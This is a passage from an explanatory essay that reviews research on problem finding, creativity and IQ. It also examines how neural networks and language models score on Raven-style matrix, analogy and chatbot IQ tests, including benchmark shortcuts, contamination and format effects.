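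Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi also gave art students tests of perception. Kovar reports that artists generally did better than other people on these tests. Among women, success in art seemed to depend almost entirely on perceptual ability, while among men perceptual ability played no part. Students of commercial art were somewhat better at problem-solving technique than students of fine art. Perceptual tests are not IQ tests, though, and the best comparison between IQ and problem finding comes from other samples.

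### Commitment, taste and money

Motivation could explain much of the result. A student who cared deeply about art would probably handle more objects, make more changes, and still be painting five years later. Kovar says that the researchers considered each student's personal involvement when they assessed problem finding, so their measure may have partly reflected commitment.

In *Encontrar problemas y creatividad*, a translated extract from the book, Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi (1984) argue that an artist starts with a vague tension and turns it into a problem that a picture can express. One student, troubled by his relations with women, was drawn to the sexually suggestive objects on the table and arranged them to represent the conflict. If he was typical, students explored for a long time because they had something they wanted to express. That is a plausible account of why people make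 art, but it is another reason to doubt that problem finding is an ability one could test separately from interest.

Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi insist that the artists who lasted were "not merely luckier or more persistent". To show this, one would have to compare students who were equally committed and differed only in how they worked.

The ratings are another difficulty. Students got credit for choosing unusual objects, and a judge may well find a drawing of unusual objects original, so the score and the rating could be related even if problem finding did nothing else for the drawing. The later measures of success depended on dealers, buyers and curators, who may have shared the professors' taste. Kovar's example of changing taste is *Moby-Dick*, which readers largely ignored in the nineteenth century and called the great American novel in the twentieth. In a decade that valued careful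 draughtsmanship more than originality, the students who planned quickly might have done better.

Leaving art is not necessarily a failure either. Some students may have needed a steady income, and the researchers name earning a living as one of the things that determine who stays.

The experiment may also have missed some problem finding. Sawyer says that the quick starters seemed to know what they would draw before they began. Some may have found their problem on the way to the studio, or worked it out in their heads while looking at the table. Kovar points out that nobody knows whether the students would have drawn differently outside the experiment. Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi had also decided that the students would make a drawing of these objects within the hour, so the students were finding a problem inside one somebody else had posed.

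### Writers, musicians and scientists

Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Moore (1985) asked middle-school pupils to write instead of draw, and found that problem finding correlated at 0.59 with the creativity of their writing. The margin of error, from 0.13 to 0.84, implies that he tested only about 16 pupils. Bouchard and Drauden used a method similar to the Chicago one with about 30 people, and found correlations from −0.45 to 0.65. Rostan (1994), in *Problem finding, problem solving, and cognitive controls*, studied 80 men who worked in art or science, some critically acclaimed and others ordinary professionals. Abdulla lists correlations from that study ranging from −0.11 to 0.65.

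Abdulla combined 40 studies with 6,649 participants in total and found an average correlation of 0.22 between problem finding and creativity, with a margin of error from 0.11 to 0.32. By the formula for pairs, the better problem finder would be the more creative person 57% of the time. The average varied by field:

| Field of the problem-finding task | Correlations | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 14 | 0.36 |
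| Everyday problems and others | 74 | 0.28 |
| Art, including music | 33 | 0.20 |
| Science and mathematics | 26 | 0.16 |
| Social problems and humanities | 49 | 0.09 |

These averages are less reliable than they look. The 196 correlations come from only 40 studies, and a single study supplied 40 of them. Abdulla's analysis treats the correlations as independent, which makes the margin of error too narrow. One correlation, from a large sample, was 0.99, and two measures that agree so closely are probably measuring almost the same thing. Without that correlation, the average falls to 0.196. A check for missing studies also gave a warning sign, which can mean that small studies with disappointing results were never published, though it can have other causes.

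How the researchers measured creativity matters even more. Nearly three quarters of the correlations used a test score, usually from a test that asks people to produce many ideas, such as listing all the square things they can think of. Someone who produces many ideas quickly will probably also produce many problems quickly, and may never do anything with either. The 35 correlations that used real products, such as drawings and compositions, averaged 0.25.

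Abdulla compares the 0.22 correlation between problem finding and creativity with an earlier meta-analysis by Kim, who found an average correlation of 0.17 between IQ and creativity. By the formula for pairs, the person with the higher IQ would be the more creative one in 56% of pairs, compared with 57% for problem finding. The two reviews covered different people and different tests, but their results are no reason to think that problem finding predicts creativity much better than IQ does.

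### Test scores at 13 and patents at 40

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth is the strongest evidence that intelligence test scores predict quite a lot about who will later do original work, even though the tests give people no opportunity to find a problem. The psychologist Julian Stanley founded the study in the early 1970s, and it is following about 5,000 people for 50 years.

The children took the SAT, the American college entrance exam, at about 12 or 13, because a test designed for their age would have been too easy to separate the bright from the exceptional. Students in the last two years of high school average around 500 on each section. A child who scores 700 in mathematics or 630 in the verbal section before turning 13 is in the top 1 in 10,000.

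Duke Today (2016) reports on 259 people who scored that high in a similar talent search at Duke University in the 1980s and 1990s. By age 40, 37% had a doctorate, 7.5% were tenured professors and 9% held a patent. Among all Americans, under 2% earn a doctorate and about 1% earn a patent, according to Lubinski and Benbow (2021).

A patent rate nine times the normal one sounds as if it must reflect a very high correlation, but it needn't. Suppose that test scores follow the normal curve, and so does whatever leads people to get patents, and that the top 1% on the latter get one. The cut-off for a patent is then 2.33 standard deviations above the average. The top 1 in 10,000 on the test average 3.96 standard deviations above the mean, so if the two things correlate at r, the group's patent rate is the area of the normal curve above this point:

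(2.33 − 3.96 × r) / √(1 − r²)

For the rate to be 9%, the point has to be 1.34, which makes r about 0.26. The same calculation for doctorates gives about 0.44. So the correlation between childhood test scores and patents may be only slightly higher than the one Abdulla found for problem finding, but even a modest correlation makes a big difference to the patent rate among the highest scorers. Still, 91% of them have no patent.

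Scores also matter within the top 1%. Lubinski and Benbow divided more than 2,300 participants into quarters by SAT score. More than 25 years later, people in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have earned a doctorate, published research or literature, obtained a patent or reached the top 5% of incomes. Wai (2005) describes an earlier comparison in which the top quarter was clearly ahead on over 90% of 37 educational measures. This counts against the popular idea that extra ability makes no difference above some fairly high level.

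Among 1,586 of the participants, those with higher mathematics scores at 13 were more likely to have a patent or a scientific publication than others with the same highest degree, so the advantage goes beyond getting into graduate school. Vanderbilt University's *SAT accurate predictor of future creativity and success for bright kids* (2006) compares 380 of the highest scorers with people who had been graduate students in top-ranked science, mathematics and engineering programmes. The two groups were equally likely to have tenure-track jobs at leading research universities. Scores from a single exam at 12 predicted an academic career about as well as admission to those programmes did ten years later, although the admissions committees had far more information.

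The type of ability mattered too. Park (2007) asked whether a child's balance of mathematical and verbal ability predicts achievement in science or in the humanities. Vanderbilt University's *Future career path of gifted youth can be predicted by age 13* (2007) reports that people with different patterns of ability followed significantly different creative and career paths.

It is harder to say whether any of this required finding problems. A professor has to choose research questions, and an inventor has to come up with something new. But a doctoral student can get a topic from a supervisor, an engineer usually works on what the company wants, and a count of patents doesn't show who saw that there was something to invent. The study is good evidence that the tests have some bearing on original work, but it doesn't show how much we can learn from them about how people choose problems.

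The objection about motivation applies here as it does to the art students. A 12-year-old who gets 700 on an exam for 17-year-olds has usually learned a lot of mathematics that school hasn't taught yet, often out of interest. That interest could contribute to both the score and the later career. Some of these children also had families and teachers who noticed the result and found them better courses. Comparisons within the top 1% reduce this problem but don't remove it, since everyone in them had been singled out as gifted.

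### Terman's missing laureates

Critics of IQ tests often cite a study begun in 1921 by Lewis Terman, the Stanford psychologist who had produced the main American version of Binet's test. Terman selected 1,528 young people with very high IQs and followed their careers. None won a Nobel Prize, but two of the candidates he had turned away did. They were Luis Alvarez, a physicist, and William Shockley, a co-inventor of the transistor, whose IQ of 129 was too low for the study. According to Nature (2016), this miss helped inspire Stanley, who suspected that a more specific test would have identified both men.

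Terman's failure to pick two future Nobel laureates is weak evidence, because Nobel Prizes are so rare. Warne, Larsen and Clark (2020), in *Low base rates and a high IQ selection threshold prevented Terman*, estimate that he chose from about 168,000 candidates. If he had chosen by lottery, each future laureate would have had a 0.9% chance of getting in. If high IQ mattered so much that a future laureate was 20 times as likely as other children to pass the test, each would still have had only an 18% chance, and Terman would have missed both with a probability of 0.82 × 0.82, or 67%. Warne, Larsen and Clark reached the same conclusion with a more careful simulation, which also allowed for the unreliability of the scores. They found no practical change to Terman's method that would have let him catch either man.

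An IQ of 129 is also high, above 97% of people on today's scale, so Shockley is hardly an example of a brilliant person who tested poorly. Nautilus adds James Watson and Richard Feynman, whose scores were too low for Mensa, the society for people in the top 2%. But that cut-off is about 130, and someone who scores just below it one day may score above it on another.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes a related point about Hunter College Elementary School in New York, which selected very young children by IQ and has produced many successful professionals but no Nobel laureates. Scores at that age predict adult scores imperfectly, because some children are lucky on the day or develop early. If the correlation were 0.7, a group of children who averaged 150 would average about 135 as adults, and far more people have an IQ of 135 than win a Nobel Prize.

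Nautilus makes a stronger argument when it points out that the most and least successful of Terman's men had similar IQs, which suggests that something else separated them, perhaps ambition or opportunity. However, everyone in the group had scored near the top of a test that may have been too easy to rank them properly. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth used a harder exam and larger groups, and it did find differences in success between higher and lower scorers.

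### An ability, a habit or an interest

If problem finding is an ability in the same sense as reasoning, people who are good at it in one field should tend to be good at it in others. Spearman found this pattern across school subjects. Studies that test artists only on drawing and pupils only on writing can't show whether it exists for problem finding.

In the 1970s the psychologist Patricia Arlin proposed that problem finding is a separate stage of thought, which people can reach only after mastering abstract reasoning. In her 1975 study, nobody who lacked such reasoning was a strong problem finder. If she were right, tests of reasoning would at least show who was not yet able to find good problems. But when Cropper and colleagues repeated the study, 14% of the people who failed the reasoning tasks were strong problem finders. Cropper and colleagues suggested that problem finding might be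 a disposition to respond creatively rather than a new level of thinking. Abdulla objects to Arlin's theory because problem finding and creativity correlate more strongly among young children (0.30) than among adults (0.21). This is weak evidence against the theory, because a correlation doesn't show how good either group is at finding problems.

Sawyer's later research suggests that finding a problem through exploration is partly a habit. He interviewed professors of art and design and concluded that the best of them teach students to work this way. If they succeed, a student who plans quickly at 19 could be exploring by 22 without gaining any new mental ability.

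Knowledge must also matter, at least outside the studio. Anyone can pick up a glass prism and see how it looks next to an old book, but judging whether a question in chemistry is both important and answerable requires knowing what chemists have already tried. Tests that ask people to list problems in everyday life require much less knowledge, and may not predict well who will choose good problems in a laboratory.

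It is fairly well established that people who explore a problem for longer tend to produce somewhat more original work, although the correlation is low and uncertain. Nobody has shown that this comes from an ability separate from intelligence. Interest, habit and knowledge of the field could account for most of the findings, including those from Chicago. To settle this, researchers would have to measure all of these, along with IQ, in the same people before their careers began, and then see which of them found problems that others thought worth solving.

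## Neural networks on matrix and analogy puzzles

Psychologists have a fair idea how people solve Raven's matrices, because they have tracked people's eyes along the rows and listened to them state the rules. A computer program may reach the same answers in a way no person would, and you can't tell this from its score. The clearest examples come from neural networks, programs whose internal numbers adjust automatically during training until they answer most example problems correctly. Unlike FAIRAVEN, they don't have the rules of the puzzles written into them by programmers.

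### A million machine-made matrices

Training a network takes far more puzzles than Raven drew, so researchers at the AI laboratory DeepMind wrote a program to generate them. *Measuring abstract reasoning in neural networks* (Barrett, Hill and colleagues, 2018) describes the resulting set of 1.2 million training puzzles, called Procedurally Generated Matrices (PGM). Each puzzle uses between one and four of 29 possible rules. Each rule combines a relation, a kind of object and an attribute, such as "progression, shape, size" for shapes that grow along a row.

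Each puzzle has eight options, so guessing gets 12.5% right. Standard image-recognition networks solved 33% to 42% of the puzzles, and a network designed to compare panels in pairs solved 62.6%. In an informal trial, people with a lot of practice scored above 80%, while newcomers often struggled.

Those test puzzles were new, but they used the same rules and values as the training puzzles. The researchers also trained the best network on puzzle sets that left something out, then tested it on puzzles that required what was missing.

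| What the training puzzles left out | Score on puzzles like the training ones | Score on puzzles with the missing part |
|---|---|---|
| Every second value of size and colour | 79.0% | 64.4% |
| Some pairs of rules, though each rule appeared separately | 63.9% | 41.9% |
| Seven of the 29 rules | 63.4% | 19.0% |
| The upper half of the range of sizes and colours | 69.3% | 17.2% |
| Any rule about the colour of shapes | 59.1% | 12.5% |

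The network did fairly well on values between those in its training data, and less well on new pairs of rules. But after training on rules about the colour of lines, it did no better than chance when the same rules applied to the colour of shapes. Barrett and colleagues say that a person would almost certainly have no trouble with that step, and that the network's solutions are very unlikely to match people's. Some of the network's failures may be due to perception rather than reasoning, since it may not have detected sizes and shades outside its training data.

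They also trained a version to name the relations, objects and attributes in each puzzle as well as solve it. This raised its score to 76.9% on the ordinary test and helped with new pairs of rules, but not with the unfamiliar range of values. When this version named everything correctly, it got 87.4% of the answers right. When it named something wrongly, it still got 34.8% right, nearly three times the rate expected from guessing.

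### How to solve a matrix without looking at it

In 2019 Zhang and colleagues released another large set, RAVEN, with more varied layouts and four rules in every puzzle. Their program made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer. Yang and Kunda (2023) argue in *Computational Models of Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices* that this made sense because anyone who missed a rule would be left with several options that fitted the rest, so only someone who found every rule could be sure of the answer.

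Unfortunately, the method also reveals the right answer. In the invented example below, the right answer is D, a large grey circle. The numbers show how often each option's size, shade and shape recur among the other seven.

| Option | RAVEN's method | Matches | Repaired method | Matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | large grey square | 10 | small black circle | 9 |
| B | small grey circle | 9 | large grey square | 9 |
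| C | large black circle | 9 | large black square | 9 |
| **D** | **large grey circle** | **14** | **large grey circle** | **9** |
| E | large grey triangle | 10 | small grey circle | 9 |
| F | medium grey circle | 9 | small black square | 9 |
| G | large white circle | 9 | large black circle | 9 |
| H | large grey star | 10 | small grey square | 9 |

RAVEN's program makes the wrong options by altering the correct answer. If that answer is a large grey circle, most of the options are large, most are grey and most are circles. One can therefore find the answer without seeing the grid, by picking the option with all three features.

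Hu and colleagues and, separately, Benny and colleagues showed that networks learn to do this. Yang and Kunda report that networks given only the options scored from over 70% to over 90%, and some did better than when given the whole puzzle. Hu's team repaired the set by choosing three attributes, giving each attribute one right and one wrong value, and using all eight combinations, as in the right half of the table. Each value then appears in four options, so no option stands out. On the repaired sets, networks given only the options scored below 20%.

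Networks that saw the whole puzzle may still have used the grid, but nobody can tell whether a high score on the original RAVEN came from good reasoning, no reasoning, or a mixture. PGM has a milder form of the same weakness, since a network that saw only the answer options scored 22.4%.

People can take this shortcut too, and low scorers on Raven's often start from the options. But a small group of students found Wang and Su's puzzles, whose wrong options came from the same method, about as hard as Raven's own, which suggests that few had noticed the shortcut. The flaw can ruin a test for networks even when it matters little in a test for people. A person sees a few dozen matrices, usually without being told the answers, whereas a network in training gets the answers to many thousands, and its settings shift towards anything that predicts them.

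### GPT-3, digit matrices and strange alphabets

Language models seemed to avoid this problem, because they learn mainly by predicting the next word in huge amounts of ordinary text, not by training on matrices. In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) tested OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on "digit matrices", which follow the rules of Raven's standard form but use digits instead of shapes so a text-only model can process them. GPT-3 did better than the average of 40 university students on every type of problem, whether it chose from options or wrote the answer, although the best student got every problem right.

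GPT-3 also beat the average score of 57 students on letter-string analogies. In these puzzles, the solver sees one string change, such as a b c d to a b c e, and has to change i j k l in the same way (to i j k m). Harder versions double the letters, reverse them or insert distractions.

Webb and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had acquired core abilities that underlie human analogy, partly because it tended to do worse on the same problems as the students did. Across types of problem, its accuracy correlated with theirs at 0.70 for letter strings and 0.39 for digit matrices. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because problems with more rules should be harder for almost any method. Features of the problems also affected GPT-3 and the students by different amounts. If both got 90% of two-rule matrices right when neither rule was a progression, the published odds ratios imply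 that they would get about 39% and 79% right, respectively, on matrices that include one.

The main objection was that GPT-3 might have relied on similar puzzles in its training text. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, were the first to test this with altered letter strings, and Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell followed. One altered alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n. If x y l k becomes x y l w, then b f z t should become b f z n. The reasoning is the same as with the ordinary alphabet, but the sequences are unlikely to appear in the model's training text.

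In their fullest report, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell tested people and three GPT models on problems using ordinary, shuffled and symbol alphabets. On the simplest problems, people averaged 75% and did about equally well with every alphabet. The models' accuracy fell sharply as the alphabet became less familiar, and GPT-4 averaged 45%. Everyone did badly on the hardest problems, with people at 26% and GPT-4 at 20%, so those scores are of little use for judging who reasons robustly.

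Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to the first round of these criticisms in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They attributed the models' errors to difficulty with counting, which language models are known to do badly and which is needed to find a letter's place in an unfamiliar alphabet. GPT-4 did about as well as people when it could write and run its own code, which it used to look up the letters' positions.

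This is a reasonable defence, since someone who miscounts may still see the analogy. But the version of GPT-4 with code usually wrote out its reasoning too, which might have helped by itself, whereas the researchers told the plain version to give only its answer. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could usually name the next or previous letter in an altered alphabet when asked directly.

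Counting can't easily explain what happened with the digit matrices, either. In the original problems the empty cell is always at the bottom right. Lewis and Mitchell moved it:

| | Original digit matrices | Empty cell moved | Symbols instead of digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 72% | 77% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81% | 48% | 79% |
| GPT-4 | 81% | 48% | 79% |

GPT-4 could locate the empty cell, so it had not simply misread the layout. The fall probably happened because language models continue a text from where it stops. When the empty cell is in its usual place at the end, the answer comes next in the text, but when the cell is in the middle, the model also has to use the text after it.

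Webb and his colleagues had invented the digit matrices themselves, and rightly said that the puzzles could not have been in GPT-3's training data. That makes contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in the training data, an unlikely explanation for its performance. GPT-4 apparently could find the rules in a new puzzle, but much less reliably when the answer didn't come at the end, so memorisation and human-like reasoning were not the only possible explanations.

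### What newer models do

Lewis and Mitchell left out "reasoning models", which write out long reasoning before they answer. Camposampiero, Hersche and colleagues (2025) tested two of them, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, on *I-RAVEN-X*, a harder text version of the repaired RAVEN with ten cells in a row instead of three and up to 1,000 values for each attribute. Under an arithmetic rule, one cell's value in each row comes from adding or subtracting the values of the others.

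| Model | Puzzles solved | Values under arithmetic rules correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| o3-mini | 81.0% | 60.8% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 82.8% | 65.8% |

GPT-4 could hardly do the arithmetic, yet it solved three quarters of the puzzles. The design of the test explains how. Two of a puzzle's three attributes can have an arithmetic rule, each with a probability of one in four, and the options offer only two values for any attribute. Consider a solver who handles every other rule perfectly but has to guess between the two values whenever there is arithmetic:

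expected score = (3/4 + 1/4 × 1/2)² = (7/8)² ≈ 76.6%

GPT-4 got exactly this score. The match is partly luck, but a solver that did no arithmetic could clearly have done as well.

Reasoning models are probably better at arithmetic rules, but the last column exaggerates the difference. Camposampiero and colleagues conclude from it that these models are far better. GPT-4 seems to have written its values without seeing the options, while the reasoning models picked an option, so they could guess between two values and be right half the time. If o3-mini worked out a fraction k of the values and guessed the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.608, so k is about 22%. For R1 it is about 32%.

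The researchers then added ten irrelevant numbers to every cell and replaced each exact value with a set of probabilities. Either change alone lowered the scores moderately, but both together lowered o3-mini's score to 17% and R1's to about 23%. The researchers did not test people, who might also do badly on such puzzles. Both models date from early 2025.

A newer test shows a similar weakness outside matrices. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) compares problems that need an inventive reading with problems that contain no trick. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got 91% of the first kind right but only 44% of the second, where it still looked for a trick about two thirds of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that mostly avoided this mistake. Someone who saw only the 91% score might wrongly conclude that GPT-5.4 was good at telling when a question called for lateral thinking.

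### Finding out how a machine got its answer

Psychologists can interpret a person's matrix score because people solve the puzzles in a small number of ways, which are roughly known. Before researchers can interpret a machine's score, they have to find out how it solves the puzzles, and they have to do this again for each new kind of system.

Hiding the grid and moving the empty cell are simple first checks. Another is to remove the answer options, as *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) does in part of its test, so that the model has to write the missing cell itself. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) suggests comparing models with people on reaction times and errors as well as accuracy, or looking for the rules in a model's internal activity.

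Researchers have begun to examine what happens inside language models as they solve analogies. *The Curious Case of Analogies* (2025) found that models often represent the relation in an analogy but then fail to apply it. A test score would not distinguish this from missing the relation altogether. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copied parts of small models' internal activity from one letter-string problem to another to see which parts changed the answer. With two worked examples, the models could usually replace the last letter of a string with the next letter in the alphabet. Replacing the first letter with the previous letter in the alphabet was much harder. One model, Gemma, got that letter right only 24% of the time, though it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly.

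## Chatbots given IQ tests

News reports about chatbots taking IQ tests usually give a single score and leave out how the model got its answers. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 136 on a test run by the website TrackingAI, higher than 99% of people, according to *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026), a report from Taiwan's ETtoday. Two versions of the model, Sol and Terra, got the same score, as did versions given the puzzles as pictures. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came next with 130.

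GPT-5.6 scored 136, the highest possible score on this test according to the site's creator, Maxim Lott, in *About TrackingAI*. The published score is an average over several runs, so the model must have answered every question correctly every time, unless rounding hides a mistake. That is impressive, but it doesn't show how much harder the questions could have been before GPT-5.6 failed, or whether Sol is better than Terra.

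### How TrackingAI tests a model

TrackingAI uses two tests and lists their results separately. The Mensa Norway test has 35 pattern puzzles much like Raven's, and anyone can take it online. TrackingAI doesn't publish the questions in the other test, called the Offline Test, so they are unlikely to be in a model's training data.

A model can have two entries for each test. For the "vision" entry it gets an image of each puzzle, and for the "verbal" entry it gets a description in words. The description changes the task because its writer has already picked out which features matter, such as the shape and the number of dots in "a circle with one dot". Carpenter and colleagues gave FAIRAVEN and BETTERAVEN the same kind of help.

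TrackingAI normally averages a model's seven most recent runs, or fewer if it hasn't had seven. Lott explains in *Frequently Asked Questions* that when a model refuses to answer, the site asks the same question ten times. If the model refuses every time, the site counts its most recent earlier answer. This rule probably matters more for the political questions the site also asks than for puzzles, but it still differs from a human IQ test, where a person gets no mark for a question left blank.

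It is possible to work out roughly how the Norwegian test turns right answers into an IQ. *AIs ranked by IQ*, an early ranking from the time when Claude 3 became the first model to pass 100, reports that each question is worth 3 points at the lower end and that random guessing gives 63.5. A perfect score is 151. All of this fits one line:

IQ ≈ 46 + 3 × number of right answers

Each of the 35 puzzles has six options, so random guessing yields an average of about 5.8 right answers. The IQ score is 46 plus 3 points per right answer, so guessing scores about 63.5 on average, and a score of 100 requires 18 right answers.

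The scale is least reliable at the ends. The Mensa Norway test gives no score below 85, so any lower scores are estimates. At the high end, about 1 person in 3,000 has an IQ of 151 or more, so a norming sample of a few thousand people would contain only one or two. In describing the site's methods, Lott doesn't explain whose scores set the norms for the Offline Test.

### One model at 145 and 73

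In early April 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had a score of 150 on the Mensa Norway test. CryptoSlate's *GPT-5.4 Pro jumps to 150 IQ on MESNA Norway test* said this was higher than 99.96% of people and associated it with Albert Einstein and Richard Feynman, although Feynman's own score was too low for Mensa. Later that month, a ranking published by Money.bg (2026) listed the model at 145 in one entry and 73 in another.

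| Model | Puzzles described in words | Puzzles shown as images |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 Expert Mode | 145 | 133 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 141 | 132 |
| GPT-5.3 | 136 | below 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 133 | 139 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 130 | below 100 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 73 | 145 |

By the formula above, 145 means 33 right answers out of 35, and 73 means 9, about three more than a guesser would get. The model that scored 73 got 130 on the Offline Test, the best result at the time. Money.bg calls the model GPT-5.5 Pro when reporting that result, probably by mistake. A model that couldn't solve pattern puzzles would not have got 130, so something else probably went wrong on the public test, perhaps with the format of the answers or the software that collected them. The average doesn't show how often this happened, because one run at 130 and six at guessing level would also average 73.

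Question format also greatly affects the other models' scores, though not always in the same direction. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost more than 30 points when given the puzzles as images, while GPT-5.4 Thinking gained 6. PsyPost describes a journal study that also found wide gaps between question formats. For comparison, the typical error in a person's score on a good IQ test is about 4 or 5 points.

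The score also depends on the test. A competing site, AI IQ, put GPT-5.4 at about 131 in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here*. Within two months, versions of GPT-5.4 received IQ scores of 73, 131, 133, 139, 145 and 150.

### The same models against people

*VRIQ* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis, 2026) tested 21 models on 1,391 new or adapted puzzles of the kinds found in IQ and aptitude tests. Each kind of puzzle has an abstract form, made of geometric shapes, and a natural form, made of pictures of real objects. Twenty volunteers answered 30 questions each, with no time limit.

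Seventeen of the models, mostly older or smaller ones, averaged 26.8% on the abstract puzzles, which is close to guessing. Of the three newest, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 41.3%, Claude Opus 5 scored 47.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 70.9%. People scored 90.3%. The table gives the percentage of right answers for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with Sol set to high reasoning effort.

| Puzzle | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | People |
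|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract: picturing objects in 3D | 23.8 | 44.8 | 85.0 |
| Abstract: rotating figures | 76.8 | 84.8 | 93.3 |
| Abstract: matrices | 46.1 | 80.1 | 88.3 |
| Abstract: odd one out | 60.4 | 65.1 | 91.7 |
| Abstract: completing sequences | 27.8 | 79.7 | 93.3 |
| **Abstract: average** | **47.0** | **70.9** | **90.3** |
| Natural: picturing objects in 3D | 50.5 | 55.0 | 96.7 |
| Natural: rotating figures | 74.2 | 35.1 | 98.3 |
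| Natural: matrices | 86.3 | 80.1 | 96.7 |
| Natural: odd one out | 89.9 | 79.9 | 98.3 |
| Natural: completing sequences | 82.0 | 85.0 | 98.3 |
| **Natural: average** | **76.6** | **67.0** | **97.7** |

Sol, which TrackingAI ranks above 99% of people, did worse than the average volunteer on every kind of puzzle. Chance can't account for differences of 20 or 30 points, even though the 20 volunteers are not a norming sample and each model answered each question only once. The mix of puzzles can't explain the differences either, since Sol was also behind on the matrices, the puzzles closest to those TrackingAI uses. The contrast is sharper for an older model, OpenAI's o3, which scored 136 on the Norwegian test in April 2025, according to CryptoSlate's *OpenAI’s o3 scores 136 on Mensa Norway test*, but got 35.5% of the abstract matrices right on VRIQ.

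Some of o3's errors came from misreading the images rather than from faulty reasoning. When it could write code to crop, zoom and turn the images, its score on the task of rotating pictures of objects rose from 40.2% to 91.8%, but its score on the abstract matrices rose only to 46.8%. The gain doesn't come purely from reading the images better, because code can also do the rotation and calculations for the model.

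To separate seeing from reasoning more carefully, Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues picked 209 of the natural puzzles that are easy to put into words. Each model had to describe the puzzle and then solve it, and another model compared the description with one that people had checked. Of Claude Opus 5's 19 wrong answers, 16 followed a correct description. For GPT-5.6 Sol it was 21 of 25. These counts, and the rest of the table, follow from the published percentages:

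| Model | Wrong answers | Wrong after a correct description | Right after a correct description | Right after a faulty description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 101 | 40 | 69% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 32 | 18 | 91% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 19 | 16 | 91% | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 21 | 88% | 88% |

Of all Opus 5's descriptions, 86% were correct, so about 16 of any 19 puzzles picked at random would have had a correct one. The results therefore don't show that the new models see well and then reason badly. The last two columns show that the quality of the description made practically no difference to the answer for Opus 5 and Sol, but a huge difference for the two older models.

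Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues suggest that a newer model may work on the puzzle before it writes anything the researchers can see, and may omit something it used from its description. The judge also disagreed with human checkers on 6% to 8% of these two models' descriptions. The safest conclusion is that the models sometimes fail on puzzles they have described correctly. It is still unclear how many of their errors come from poor reasoning.

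### Text for models, pictures for people

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, which introduced the NeuroCognition benchmark, tested ten models on matrices in two formats: pictures from the RAVEN set and strings of letters and symbols. Nine people got 43% of the text matrices right when they chose from eight options and 44% when they had to write the answer. People in an earlier study had averaged 81% on the pictures. The models did better with text than with pictures. GPT-5, for example, outscored people on the text matrices, with 54% when given options and about 61% without them.

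The text and picture puzzles were different, and different people took them, so the format may not explain the whole gap. In a second test, which makes a fairer comparison, the player has to find tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes that can't contain one. The same 11 people did about equally well with text and pictures. On one version, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the researchers added text that contained no new information.

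People and models also struggled with different parts of this task. People averaged 0.90 when they had to remember which boxes they had opened, and 0.98 when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had this record, but several still scored near zero on the harder picture version. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the easier pictures varied widely across three identical runs, with a mean of 0.41 and a standard deviation of 0.38.

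A model can score above or below the average person on an IQ test depending on the format. Tests for people can use any convenient format, because everyone is ranked on the same one and people who do well on one format tend to do well on others.

### What would give a model's IQ a meaning

In *Position*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) call on researchers to stop evaluating AI with human tests. They compare this to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but nobody would conclude from a reading of 0 that the robot was dead. In their view, an IQ score has meaning only within the population on which the test's makers tried it out, which doesn't include AI models.

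Part of the problem is that a model's rank has to come from norms based on people's scores. The rank is harmless as a statement about right answers, such as "GPT-5.6 got as many right as someone in the top 1%." It becomes misleading when readers assume that the model has whatever else people in the top 1% usually have.

In Scientific American's *I Gave ChatGPT an IQ Test. Here's What I Discovered*, a psychologist gave ChatGPT parts of a standard IQ test. It got full marks for defining words and the highest possible scores on two other verbal parts. Vocabulary is a good indicator of general ability in people, because those who reason well tend to pick up more words from what they hear and read. A language model has trained on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so its vocabulary would be large even if it reasoned poorly.

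Contamination can raise scores too, because a model that has trained on the questions may recall the answers. Suppose a model can solve 23 of the 35 Norwegian puzzles, which would give it an IQ of about 115. If it has also memorised the answers to half of the other 12, it will get 29 right and score about 133. In April 2025, o3 scored 136 on the public test but only 116 on the Offline Test. Memorised answers could explain a gap of that size, but so could harder questions on the Offline Test.

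Keeping a test unpublished largely prevents models from memorising it, but developers can still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles, much as some parents coach children for a school's entrance test. Most models did better on VRIQ's natural puzzles, which the researchers wrote themselves, than on its abstract ones, some of which came from public exam papers. This is some evidence that memorising wasn't the main influence on the VRIQ results.

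Even a fresh test with perfect norms would need measurement invariance, which Sühr and colleagues take to mean that a person and a model of equal ability have the same chance of each score on every question. Studies of the Flynn effect found that this condition can fail even between two generations of the same population.

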